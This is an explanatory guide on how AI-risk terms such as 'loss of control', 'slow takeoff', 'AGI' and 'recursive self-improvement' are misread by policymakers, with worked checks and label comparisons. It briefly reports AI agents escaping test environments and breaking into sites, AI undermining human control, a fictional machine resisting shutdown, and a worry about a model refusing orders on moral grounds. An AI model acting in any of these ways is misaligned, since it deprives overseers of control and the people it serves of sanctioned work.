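# Choosing terms for AI risk that policymakers will understand

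## What decision-makers hear when specialists talk about AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm, whether through misuse, accidents, or systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Researchers in universities, AI companies and government institutes study it, but much of what they learn reaches governments second-hand, through ministerial briefings, think-tank papers and speeches that advisers helped write. Decision-makers, meaning the legislators, ministers, officials and advisers who act on this material, seldom have time to read the research itself, so the wording matters a great deal. A misreading occurs when a listener understands a term differently from the speaker and the difference could change a decision.

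Five terms recur in discussions of AI risk. An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images, predictions or other output. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) defines an AI agent for policy readers as an AI tool with the power to take action on its own. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

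A US Senate hearing in May 2023 shows how differently a specialist and a policymaker can understand the same warning. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, had once described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read the sentence back to him and suggested that he may have meant jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman then talks at some length about jobs without correcting him. Gary Marcus, a scientist testifying beside Altman, pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had still not named it. When Blumenthal gave him another chance, Altman answered that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Blumenthal may have been steering the conversation,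 since he had already raised jobs in his opening remarks.

### Label, definition, connotation and frame

People tend to conflate four things when they say that a term is unclear. One is the label, which is the word or short phrase itself. "Pacing", a recent American label for slowing AI progress, has no agreed meaning. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, called the term vague and noted that it could cover many different policies.

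RAND and the Centre for Future Generations (2025), two policy research organisations, defined AGI as AI systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. This definition doesn't cover physical labour, and it leaves open whether the system acts without supervision.

A label's connotation is what it suggests beyond its definition. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from the film *The Matrix* and said its rogue army of machines was a form of AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025). He explained the term as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. The think tanks' definition also includes matching human capabilities, but not acting without human intervention or being part of an army.

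A frame is a way of presenting a matter that makes some aspects stand out over others. In his next sentences, Krishnamoorthi said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and that Congress needed to wake up. In that frame, the main question is who builds AGI first. A specialist who wants to warn that nobody could control such a system, whoever built it, has to counter that frame as well as explain the term.

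Specialists can also use the same term to mean different things. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and AI Impacts, a research group, has compared two definitions of a slow takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as one that lasts decades or centuries. For the AI researcher Paul Christiano, it means that world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, about six times the recent rate for the world economy, so a finance minister would not think of Christiano's slow takeoff as slow.

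In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) thought this slow version more likely and wrote that it seems to mean "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner". Yudkowsky, another long-standing writer on AI risk, objected to that phrasing as disingenuous. In *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the writer admitted to having long thought the term referred to calendar time, and predicted that policymakers would make the same mistake and conclude that they had longer to prepare. This is one insider's experience and a forecast, not a documented case of a policymaker making the mistake, though it is easy to imagine one doing so.

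### "Loss of control" on its way to Parliament

When a term loses its definition, most of the steps happen in private briefings, but for "loss of control" they happened publicly in Britain over about a year.

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, commissioned by 30 countries and written by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes two ways people could lose control of AI. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising proper oversight because a system's decisions are too opaque or too fast to follow, because they trust automation too much, or because competition pushes them to automate more than they can supervise. In active loss of control, the AI system undermines human control. This may happen because someone designed it to do so or because of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.

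In July 2025, six months after the scientific report, the think tank RAND Europe published a study for the British government on preparing for loss-of-control incidents. The people planning for these incidents still had no agreed definition of them, and one of the study's main recommendations was that governments and developers establish a clear, shared one.

The House of Lords Library, which writes background papers for members of the upper house, then prepared a careful staff note for a short debate on 8 January 2026. The note described both routes and briefly explained misalignment. It reported that the experts thought AI systems at that time could not undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. It also quoted in full the warning that had prompted the debate, from Sir Ken McCallum, head of the security service MI5.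 McCallum spoke of "potential future risks" from autonomous systems that may evade human oversight, and added that he was not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the debate. In Hansard (2026), the official record, his written question uses McCallum's words "potential future risks". In his speech, which he prepared with support from the campaign group ControlAI, he left out "potential future" and said MI5 had warned of "risks from non-human … AI systems". Within five minutes he had also mentioned the film *Ex Machina*, in which the machine does not let anyone switch it off.

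Baroness Kidron also spoke of AI evading control, but the danger she saw as nearer was reliance on foreign suppliers whose systems the state can neither inspect nor stop using. Baroness Foster divided the harms of autonomous systems into intentional and unintentional ones, a division the Library had made within active loss of control, and then discussed unregulated talking teddy bears. The Library's note explained that loss of control has a passive and an active form, but none of the first eight speakers did.

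Not all of this is error. Kidron spoke of systems in which nobody is responsible, nobody can see clearly and nobody can intervene in time, which is close to passive loss of control, and she may have been widening the subject on purpose. But a government locked in to one supplier has lost control over a company, which can happen even when the AI works as its makers intended. The readings also lead to different laws. Fairfax wanted Britain to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, on its soil. Kidron wanted onshore audits and public purchasing that builds domestic capability. A minister who promised only to "keep AI under control" could have satisfied either of them on paper.

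The same House returned to the subject on 26 January, in an exchange published in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The government said that the definition of superintelligence is itself debated. Someone then asked what labour-market risks come with superintelligent AI "as distinct from generative AI", the kind that produces text and images. The minister answered this question about jobs by citing the growth of AI capabilities and research on capabilities that would test the limits of human control. Blumenthal had made the opposite shift, turning a remark about human survival into a question about jobs.

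Keller (2024), in *Beyond the Buzz*, attributed some of this to a lack of time. Keller argued that AI terms may mean something quite different to the public than to researchers, and that policymakers repeat them without always having had the chance to check their meaning. This is an opinion piece without data, but it is consistent with the Lords debate, where every speaker had access to a sound explanation beforehand.

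### Two kinds of framing effect

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how someone presents an issue. Researchers use the term for two different things, and the difference matters when choosing words.

Equivalence framing presents the same facts in different words. The standard demonstration is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981). They asked students in Stanford and British Columbia to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under programme C, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600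 would.

| Wording of the outcome | Chose the certain option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (A or B) | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (C or D) | 22% | 78% |

A and C are the same programme, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. B and D are also the same, and every option saves 200 lives on average. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the choices reversed because people judge outcomes against a reference point. People tend to take a sure gain, such as 200 survivors when everyone was expected to die, but gamble to avoid a sure loss, such as 400 deaths when everyone was expected to live. The choices were hypothetical and the respondents were students, but Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Other researchers have since run experiments on the wording of AI risk itself.

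Emphasis framing means stressing some aspects of an issue over others, which changes the considerations the listener receives. The usual reference is Entman's *Framing* (1993), which defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can include a definition of a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though not every frame includes all four. Entman's example was American news coverage that used the cold war frame, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side. He also cited survey research in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

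Both equivalence framing and emphasis framing appear in the Lords debate. Fairfax told the peers that the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. A speaker who instead gave the same estimate as a 75% to 90% chance that AI does not destroy humanity would be using equivalence framing. Choosing between "loss of control" and "dependence on foreign suppliers" is emphasis framing, because the two phrases pick out different facts. A listener whose view changes when the same outcome is described differently is being inconsistent, but one who worries about foreign suppliers and not about loss of control is not, and may simply disagree about the risks.

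Entman's account also explains why a carefully chosen emphasis can fail. Listeners interpret anything new through frames, or clusters of ideas, that they already hold. They can remember a passing remark that fits those ideas and miss a repeated point that doesn't. Blumenthal already had automation and employment in mind, so he interpreted a sentence about the end of humanity as one about jobs. Entman added, following the sociologist William Gamson, that a widely accepted term can carry a frame, so anyone who uses a different term risks losing credibility or not being understood at all.

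### How much of the vocabulary listeners already know

Little direct evidence exists on what decision-makers know about AI. The most useful survey covers local elected officials in the United States, who matter partly because their rules can shape state law. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in May and June 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. When asked to imagine having to make decisions about AI in their current position, 54% did not feel adequately informed to do so (the summary gives 52%), while 30% did. Asked whether AI would increase international conflicts, 26% answered "I don't know". Yet support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two waves, so many of these officials favoured regulating AI even though they did not feel informed enough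 to make decisions about it.

Officials who chose to answer the survey may differ from those who did not, and each wave drew a separate sample. Hatz and colleagues warned that the results may not apply to state or federal officials or to other countries. The second wave is also more than three years old, and the survey measured how informed respondents felt but did not test whether they understood any particular term.

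The evidence on national legislators is mostly anecdotal. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 meeting where members of a US congressional subcommittee discussed their worries about AI. One member raised the problem of federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness, and a third was concerned that a model might block lethal military action on moral grounds. All of these are AI risks in ordinary English, so a specialist who uses "AI risk" to mean loss of control is using a narrower sense than these legislators.

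Staff who write for legislators work with the same unsettled vocabulary. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* told Congress that AI has no single, widely agreed definition. The service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) glossed "agentic" as autonomous, or independent, and then borrowed a definition from IBM, in which such a system pursues a goal "with limited supervision". A reader who remembers only "independent" may picture a system with no supervisor, although IBM's definition implies that there is one.

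Experts in AI do not necessarily know the safety vocabulary either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Asked about the alignment problem, 33% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans. It was 63% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with quite different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

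Part of this is ordinary specialisation, since 41% of the same experts were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning. Field also suggested that some scepticism about catastrophic risk comes from not knowing the literature, but the evidence for that is thin. Experts who knew instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who are already worried have more reason to learn the terms. Short readings on AI safety also had no clear effect on respondents' opinions. The response rate was only about 10%, so the exact percentages are uncertain too. Even so, an adviser who puts "instrumental convergence" into a minister's brief without explaining it is using a term that most of the AI experts in Field's sample barely knew.

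## How to check whether a term will be misread

An adviser can catch many misreadings before a briefing by putting each important term through a short check:

1. Write down the intended meaning in one sentence, without other specialist words.
2. Write down what an outsider would take the term to mean, going by everyday speech, the news and films.
3. Name the decision that each reading would support.
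4. Judge what it would cost if the listener acted on the wrong reading.

Naming the decision each reading would lead to separates misreadings from quibbles. Many terms are loose, but if both readings would lead a minister to the same decision, the adviser can leave the term alone. Judging how much harm a misreading would do also matters, because replacing a familiar term has drawbacks too, as Entman warned. If the harm would be small, a short definition beside the term is usually enough.

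Specialists find it hardest to write down how an outsider would read the term, because they can't easily forget its technical meaning. A colleague from another department can often do this in a minute. Interviews and trials are more reliable, but few people will run them on every draft.

### The climate scientists' list

Climate science offers a model for the first half of this check. Somerville and Hassol (2011), in *Communicating the science of climate change*, published a table of terms that mean one thing to scientists and another to the public, drawn from a list they had been compiling for years. These are five of its thirteen entries:

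| Scientific term | What the public hears | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| positive feedback | good response, praise | vicious cycle, self-reinforcing cycle |
| bias | distortion, political motive | offset from an observation |
| uncertainty | ignorance | range |
| manipulation | illicit tampering | scientific data processing |
| positive trend | good trend | upward trend |

"Positive feedback" shows why the check should include the decision a listener would make after hearing the term. Climate scientists use it to mean a process that amplifies itself, such as when warming melts ice, exposing a darker surface that absorbs more sunlight and raises the temperature further. A listener who thinks it means praise will hear good news and see no reason to act. "Positive trend" can also make bad news sound good, but a chart beside it would usually correct the mistake.

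Somerville and Hassol also warned about phrases that contain no jargon. Scientists who call warming "inevitable" mean that some further warming is unavoidable, but listeners may conclude that nothing can be done. "Contributes to" makes human activity sound like a minor cause when it is the main one.

In a later exchange in Physics Today, Adair compared the list to "sales jargon" designed to incite the public. Somerville and Hassol replied that they were selling only clearer communication. Adair's criticism is fair for "vicious cycle", which adds a judgement that "positive feedback" doesn't contain. But "self-reinforcing cycle" fixes the misreading without adding alarm. Some of the replacements also lose information. "Range" can replace "uncertainty" only when scientists have a range to give, and for many AI risks they have no agreed range. The list is based on experience, and the article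 doesn't report any test of whether people understand the replacements better.

AI specialists can borrow some entries directly from the longer list in *Susan Joy Hassol’s list of words that mean different things to scientists*, including "model", "bias", "risk", "manipulation" and "catastrophic", which all appear in AI briefings.

### Kinds of misreading

Some technical terms are also everyday words, and outsiders will read them in the everyday sense. In 2009 someone published stolen emails by prominent climate scientists, and much of the uproar centred on a misreading of the word "trick", according to Grist (2011), an environmental news site. Scientists often use the word for a neat method, but most other people use it for a deception. Investigations cleared the researchers, but Somerville and Hassol observed that the media had covered the accusations prominently and paid little attention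 to the outcome. In AI, the word "safety" is open to a similar misreading.

Other terms have several technical senses, so even a well-informed listener can pick the wrong one. "Recursive self-improvement" is the main current example. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes an easy version, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop better AI, from a hard version, in which a system redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals. *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* reserves the phrase for a system that rewrites the algorithm it runs on, which is how Yudkowsky used it in 2008, and treats OpenAI's plans for automated researchers as something different. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who uses "prosaic" for a milder version, a compounding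 speedup in the productivity of AI labs.

The difference between these senses would matter in legislation, because a law that applied to any company engaged in recursive self-improvement could cover several companies now under Clark's prosaic sense and perhaps none under the hard one. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is, which is a fair question about the prosaic sense, where one system builds another.

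A term's connotations can also mislead even when its definition is right. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, objected to calling AI agents "rogue" after they had escaped their test environments and broken into online sites, saying the word was an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other issues. A rogue chooses to break the rules, so the word directs attention to the machine's character. In one of the incidents, OpenAI seems to have known for many months what its agents had done without disclosing it, and a legislator thinking about a rebellious machine may not ask about the company.

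Jargon that conveys nothing is easier to spot. In Mooney (2010), *What's Hot in Climate Science Today?*, Hassol recalls people trying to sound smart who said "anthropomorphic" when they meant "anthropogenic". She and Somerville recommend "human-caused" instead. Cunningham's catalogue includes acronyms from AI writers such as ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), SAR (superhuman AI researcher) and PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). A listener who doesn't know an acronym can ask what it means, but many people won't in a crowded meeting, and then they can't use the sentence to make a decision.

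Finally, some terms imply a sharp threshold when the change they describe is gradual. "Recursive self-improvement" also has this problem. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that it will not begin at a precise time, though he still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. An official who expects a single moment when recursive self-improvement or "AGI" arrives may wait for somebody to announce it.

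### Running the check on "slow takeoff"

Christiano's 2018 definition makes the intended meaning of "slow takeoff" easy to write down. World output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Any other takeoff counts as fast. Cunningham also quotes the idea behind the test: in a slow takeoff, AI brings a continuous acceleration across the economy or a large firm, while in a fast one, a small group makes something more like a breakthrough. The definition specifies that a very large economic change comes before an enormous one, but it doesn't give a start date.

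The scenarios below use invented dates and figures, with world output at the end of 2027 as 100.

| End of year | "Slow" takeoff, 2027 to 2032 | "Fast" takeoff, starting in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 100 |
| 2031 | 213 | 113 |
| 2032 | 427 | 116 |
| 2039 | takeoff already over | 143 |
| 2040 | takeoff already over | 285 |

In the slow scenario, annual growth climbs from 10% in 2028 to 35% in 2031, so output doubles over four years. It then doubles again in 2032. In the fast scenario, the economy grows by an ordinary 3% a year until 2039 and then doubles within a year, without first doubling over four years. The "slow" takeoff ends about seven years before the "fast" one starts.

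An outsider is likely to hear "slow" as "far off", as Raymond Arnold (Raemon) predicted in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Arnold thought that a gradual takeoff would, if anything, finish at an earlier date, because AI would contribute to AI development throughout, whereas in a sudden takeoff developers would make little serious use of it until near the end. He suggested that the confusion arose because Christiano, who popularised the term, happened to expect a takeoff that was both smoother and later.

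The two readings support different decisions. A minister who takes "slow" to mean "far off" can reasonably leave the matter to the next government. One who understands Christiano's meaning has reason to prepare now and to ask the finance ministry to watch for unusual growth. On the invented dates, a minister who waited five years from 2027 would miss the whole takeoff. A minister who made the opposite mistake, and took "fast" to mean "soon", would rush through measures against something that starts in 2040. That would waste money and credibility but leave time to correct the error.

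However, listeners who hear "slow takeoff" as "far off" are sometimes right about what the speaker believes. Yudkowsky disliked Christiano's word "sooner" because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects later, counting from today. The effects come sooner only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, and Yudkowsky added that this date depends on one's beliefs about how AI improves. Someone could just as easily imagine a fast takeoff in 2027 and a slow one from 2040 to 2045. Neither "fast" nor "slow" gives a date, so the speaker has to supply one.

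The label doesn't give a reliable duration either. AI Impacts also reports that Bostrom defines a moderate takeoff as lasting months or years and a fast one as lasting minutes to days. The invented slow takeoff of 2027 to 2032 would be moderate by his definition.

### Replies and alternatives

Some readers found the usual terms natural. One reader who replied to Arnold took "fast" to mean the slope of the curve, so that a fast takeoff is steep whenever it happens. Another said that flying from Los Angeles to New York on Friday is faster than driving there on Monday, even though the flight arrives later. This is a reasonable use of the word, but someone who has asked how soon AI will transform the economy will probably take "fast" to mean "soon". The first reader agreed that the difference in readings strengthened Arnold's argument, and suggested calling the takeoff "rapid" or "gradual" and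 its onset "soon" or "late".

Arnold proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". The second pair had been in use for longer, and listeners were less likely to mishear "hard" as "short" than "sharp". He would also have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous", but doubted that people would keep using words with so many syllables.

None of these pairs suggests a date, which is an improvement, but they still need checking. A finance minister who hopes for a soft landing for the economy may think a "soft takeoff" is one that goes well, and "smooth" has the same problem. A reply on LessWrong similarly objected that these words still make progress sound steady enough for ordinary people to keep track and stay in control. Arnold answered that writers should avoid misleading connotations but not fight over every political implication of a term, partly because the line between clarity and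 manipulation is blurry. Another reader proposed naming the unit of time, as in "months-long takeoff" or "years-long takeoff". This is probably the best option for a briefing, because the listener doesn't need to learn a special meaning.

"Slow" can also suggest that a takeoff will be manageable, even to someone who understands the dates correctly. The blogger Scott Alexander used it in roughly this sense in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, where he wrote that a slow takeoff would leave time to prepare, to test AI systems slightly below human level, and to get governments on board. He added that it would also be muddled and hard to control. He later took back the word "slow" when writing about a model by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

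Davidson's model simulates a feedback loop in which better AI attracts investment and speeds up research, which produces better AI. Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, whether or not employers have adopted it. His central estimate was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Progress in the model is gradual, but all of it would fit inside a single five-year British parliament. Alexander compared this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only a little higher than the one beside it. The estimate depends on many guesses.

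The harm to policymakers is still a prediction. Arnold offered to bet that the term would have real-world consequences, but neither he nor the people who replied to him tested how policymakers understand it.

There is some evidence that "takeoff" confuses even people who write about AI. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a policy debate, describes "fast takeoff" scenarios as ones in which superintelligent models arrive in the next few years, which is a claim about timing, not speed. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* gives the standard definition, from memory, as several months of very high growth. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* can only offer a guess at what Sam Altman means by "slow takeoff". Anyone who takes "slow" to mean "far off" would think that last title contradicts itself. These are only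 a few written examples, so they don't show how common the confusion is, but if specialists misread the term, officials are unlikely to do better.

### The terms in use in 2026

"Slow" and "fast" are still used despite the criticism. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, uses both but prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year once AI can do all of their intellectual work. Even in what she calls a slow takeoff, the world becomes unrecognisable within a matter of years after science is automated.

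Cotra also suspects that most people who are sceptical of catastrophic risk expect no takeoff at all, and think that automating research might speed it up modestly or merely keep it from stagnating. A minister who hears that experts are divided between slow and fast takeoff would not learn that this group exists. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project complains mildly of a similar simplification, in which the public sees its members as the people who think AI will be fast and their best-known critics as the people who think it will be slow. The group's own forecasts are more specific. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps the word "takeoff" but ties it to milestones such as the full automation of coding.

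Some writers now use "takeoff" without an adjective. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, refers to "the AI takeoff" when summarising a RAND paper on American strategy. General readers still encounter the older terms too. The introduction to Naam (2026), *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, explains the idea with "fast takeoff" and "FOOM", which imitates the sound of something going up very suddenly.

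"Recursive self-improvement" was the phrase that spread most visibly in 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes how it spread rapidly on social media after Anthropic reported how much of its code its own AI was writing. In Cunningham's catalogue of terms from 1965 to June 2026, only a few became shared vocabulary, including "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement". Most of the others appeared only once. Other people are therefore unlikely to adopt a label that an adviser invents, even if it is better, but they can understand a plain description the first time they read it.

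Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, written for a news site that covers US government technology, says AI is speeding up research, "potentially creating a runaway loop". This wording is similar to "vicious cycle", Somerville and Hassol's replacement for "positive feedback", and has the same weakness. "Runaway" implies that nothing will slow the loop down, which sceptics such as Naam dispute. "AI that speeds up AI research" leaves open whether something will.

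"Timelines" also needs checking. Specialists use it for the time until some milestone, but Mowshowitz lists six milestones they may mean, including an AI system with particular capabilities, a physical effect on the world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone. An official who hears that "timelines are three years" may prepare for the wrong one. Instead of "short timelines and a slow takeoff", an adviser could write: "AI may be able to do the work of human researchers by 2028, and may far exceed them about four years later." The dates are invented, but a minister who disagreed with them would know what to ask about.

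## How to name and define the AI systems in question

A writer naming AI systems in a briefing should first describe them in a plain sentence, then choose a label that covers them, and then define it. Writers who start with the label tend to end up with one that doesn't match the systems they discuss. For example, a paper on "frontier AI" might discuss scam calls made with a small, free voice model, which the term doesn't cover.

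A plain description of the systems should make clear whether they already exist, whether they do many kinds of task or only one, and whether the concern is limited to the most capable models or includes cheaper ones that far more people can get. An adviser worried about attacks on hospital networks might write about "AI models, including small ones that anyone can download, that can carry out a cyberattack with little human help." This description works better than a label here because "frontier AI" would leave out the small models, "AGI" would suggest that the danger lies in the future, and "AI" alone would include the hospital's appointment software.

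### Seven labels compared

Most briefings need a shorter name somewhere. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI systems and sorted the terms by what they describe: the system's form, the technical path towards it, its effects on society, or its dangerous capabilities. For example, "AGI" describes a form, and "transformative AI" describes effects. The plain sentence usually shows which of these matters. Maas thought effects and capabilities were generally a better basis for regulation, because a system can do great harm without being fully general or resembling a human mind.

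Oliver Guest's *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* (2023) is more practical, although parts of it are now out of date. Guest wrote it for people who brief non-specialists on extreme risks, and compared all the labels below except plain "AI". He liked "advanced AI" as a default because it is neutral and free of jargon, and "frontier AI" for the leading current models. He expected "transformative AI" and "superintelligence" to work worse than the others with non-technical audiences. The comparison rests on his own judgement and comments from colleagues, and the paper reports no interviews with officials. The third column of this table is partly guesswork for the same reason.

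| Label | Usual meaning | What an official may hear | When it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, text, decisions or other output | Chatbots, or a humanoid robot | Titles and opening sentences, with something narrower to follow |
| Advanced AI | AI more capable than most, to a degree the writer has to state | Whichever product impressed them last | Speeches and letters to general readers |
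| Frontier AI | The most capable general models at a given time; in some US state laws, models above a fixed amount of training computation | Discovery and innovation, or the industry's own term | Rules and risks that concern the leading developers |
| General-purpose AI | AI that can do a wide range of tasks, well or badly | In Brussels, a legal category; elsewhere, office software | EU law, and risks that come from breadth of use |
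| AGI | AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks | Science fiction, or a sales pitch | Discussing what AI companies say they are building |
| Transformative AI | AI whose effects rival those of the industrial revolution | A management slogan | Economic forecasts that state the growth rate |
| Superintelligence | AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field | Science fiction or, in Washington since September 2026, possibly any AI | Proposals about systems beyond human ability |

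"Advanced AI" has the safest tone of these terms but the vaguest meaning. Guest pointed out that a reader would need to know what share of today's systems count as advanced, and what share will in a few years. Among the specialists who commented on his draft, one used the term only for systems significantly more sophisticated than any that exist, while another used it for the leading systems of the day. A minister who promises "tests for advanced AI" could therefore be committing to tests that start next month or to tests with no set date.

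"General-purpose AI" includes much less capable systems than it may appear to. It covers GPT-4, a model from 2023, as well as a hypothetical future AGI. That breadth is useful in a law about the whole supply chain, but a writer who means dangerous systems has to add a qualifier such as "highly capable".

"AGI" has the opposite problem, since it sounds specific but is defined in different ways. OpenAI has defined it as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", whereas the RAND and Centre for Future Generations definition only requires them to match humans at most economically useful cognitive work. A system as good as an ordinary accountant, lawyer and programmer might meet the second definition but not the first. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) deliberately leaves the term undefined because the dispute over it is part of the paper's subject. The AI Now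 Institute's *The AGI Mythology* traces how companies such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came to regret the company's attachment to it. In a remark quoted under Guest's post, he called "AGI" confusing because it stresses generality above all else. GPT-3 was already general, he said, yet nobody at OpenAI felt comfortable calling it AGI.

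Maas argued, reasonably, that vagueness is not enough reason to drop the term "AGI", since governments have environmental policies even though nobody has settled the boundaries of "the environment". He also thought that the term could help the public hold companies to account, since several of them say that they intend to build AGI, and voters may want a say in that whether or not the companies succeed. But he doubted that anyone could write clear legal duties around it. "AGI" is therefore a useful term for asking a chief executive about the company's plans, but a poor choice for a clause that imposes fines.

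"Transformative AI" is less common outside specialist circles. The researcher Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra proposed a measurable version, software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. That would mean growth of about 30% a year, compared with about 3% today. Guest objected that AI could transform the world in other ways, such as by causing human extinction. One of his commenters noted that some people use the term for a particular system and others for a general state of affairs. Officials who are used to hearing about "digital transformation" may also not realize that the term refers to something unusual.

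### What has changed since 2023

In 2023 and 2024, governments had not settled on a name for the leading AI models. In *The Knowns and Unknowns of Crossing the AI Frontier*, Forrest found three in official documents: "dual-use foundation models" in a White House order, "frontier AI" in British papers, and "advanced AI" in the title of an international scientific report. Since then, "frontier" has prevailed in American state law. California, New York and Illinois all have statutes on frontier models, so an adviser there who prefers another term has to explain how it relates to the statutory one.

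Guest suggested "highly capable foundation model" as a near-synonym that policymakers might find easier, because "foundation model" appeared so often in drafts of the EU's AI Act. The final Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" instead, so his term would now sound slightly out of date in Brussels. The American definitions of a frontier model still use "foundation model".

The reception of "superintelligence" has changed most. Guest expected the word to strike many people as science fiction, and it probably still strikes some of them that way, but legislators now use it. The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. A year earlier, at a news conference in Washington with President Trump, a business leader said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that artificial superintelligence would follow. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes the remark with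 scorn. The word is now familiar enough to use in a briefing, but listeners have met it in several senses, so it needs a definition in the same sentence.

### The trouble with "AI" on its own

People disagree about what "AI" covers, which is easy to forget because the word is so familiar. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) asked 98 AI researchers in 2019 whether six technologies relied on AI. Of these researchers, 93% said the voice assistant Siri did, 80% said automated licence plate readers did, and 74% said the same of software that compares police booking photographs. The share fell to 60% for robot vacuum cleaners, 11% for infrared cameras and zero for binoculars. In earlier research, some of the same team had found that city employees did not think of plate readers or photo-comparison software as AI. Officials like these could apply a new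 rule on "AI" to chatbots but not to plate readers.

Krafft and colleagues compared how AI researchers and policy documents define AI. Some definitions compare AI with people, describing it as machines that do what requires intelligence in humans. Others describe it by function, as systems that pursue goals or draw inferences well by some mathematical standard. Of the 18 researchers who wrote their own definition, 72% gave a functional one, and in a second survey of 86 researchers, 65% picked a functional example as the best. In 40 policy documents from governments, companies and campaign groups, 57% of the definitions compared AI with people. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

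The team worried that comparing AI with people would draw policymakers' attention to hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use. They recommended an OECD definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This definition clearly covers existing systems such as licence plate readers.

Eighteen written definitions is a small sample, and a Microsoft policy document is weak evidence of what a legislator thinks. The study also predates ChatGPT. Software that writes, argues and programs at a human level is now on sale, so a definition that compares AI with people no longer covers only future systems. Such a definition still tends to leave out the plate readers, though, so that part of the argument holds.

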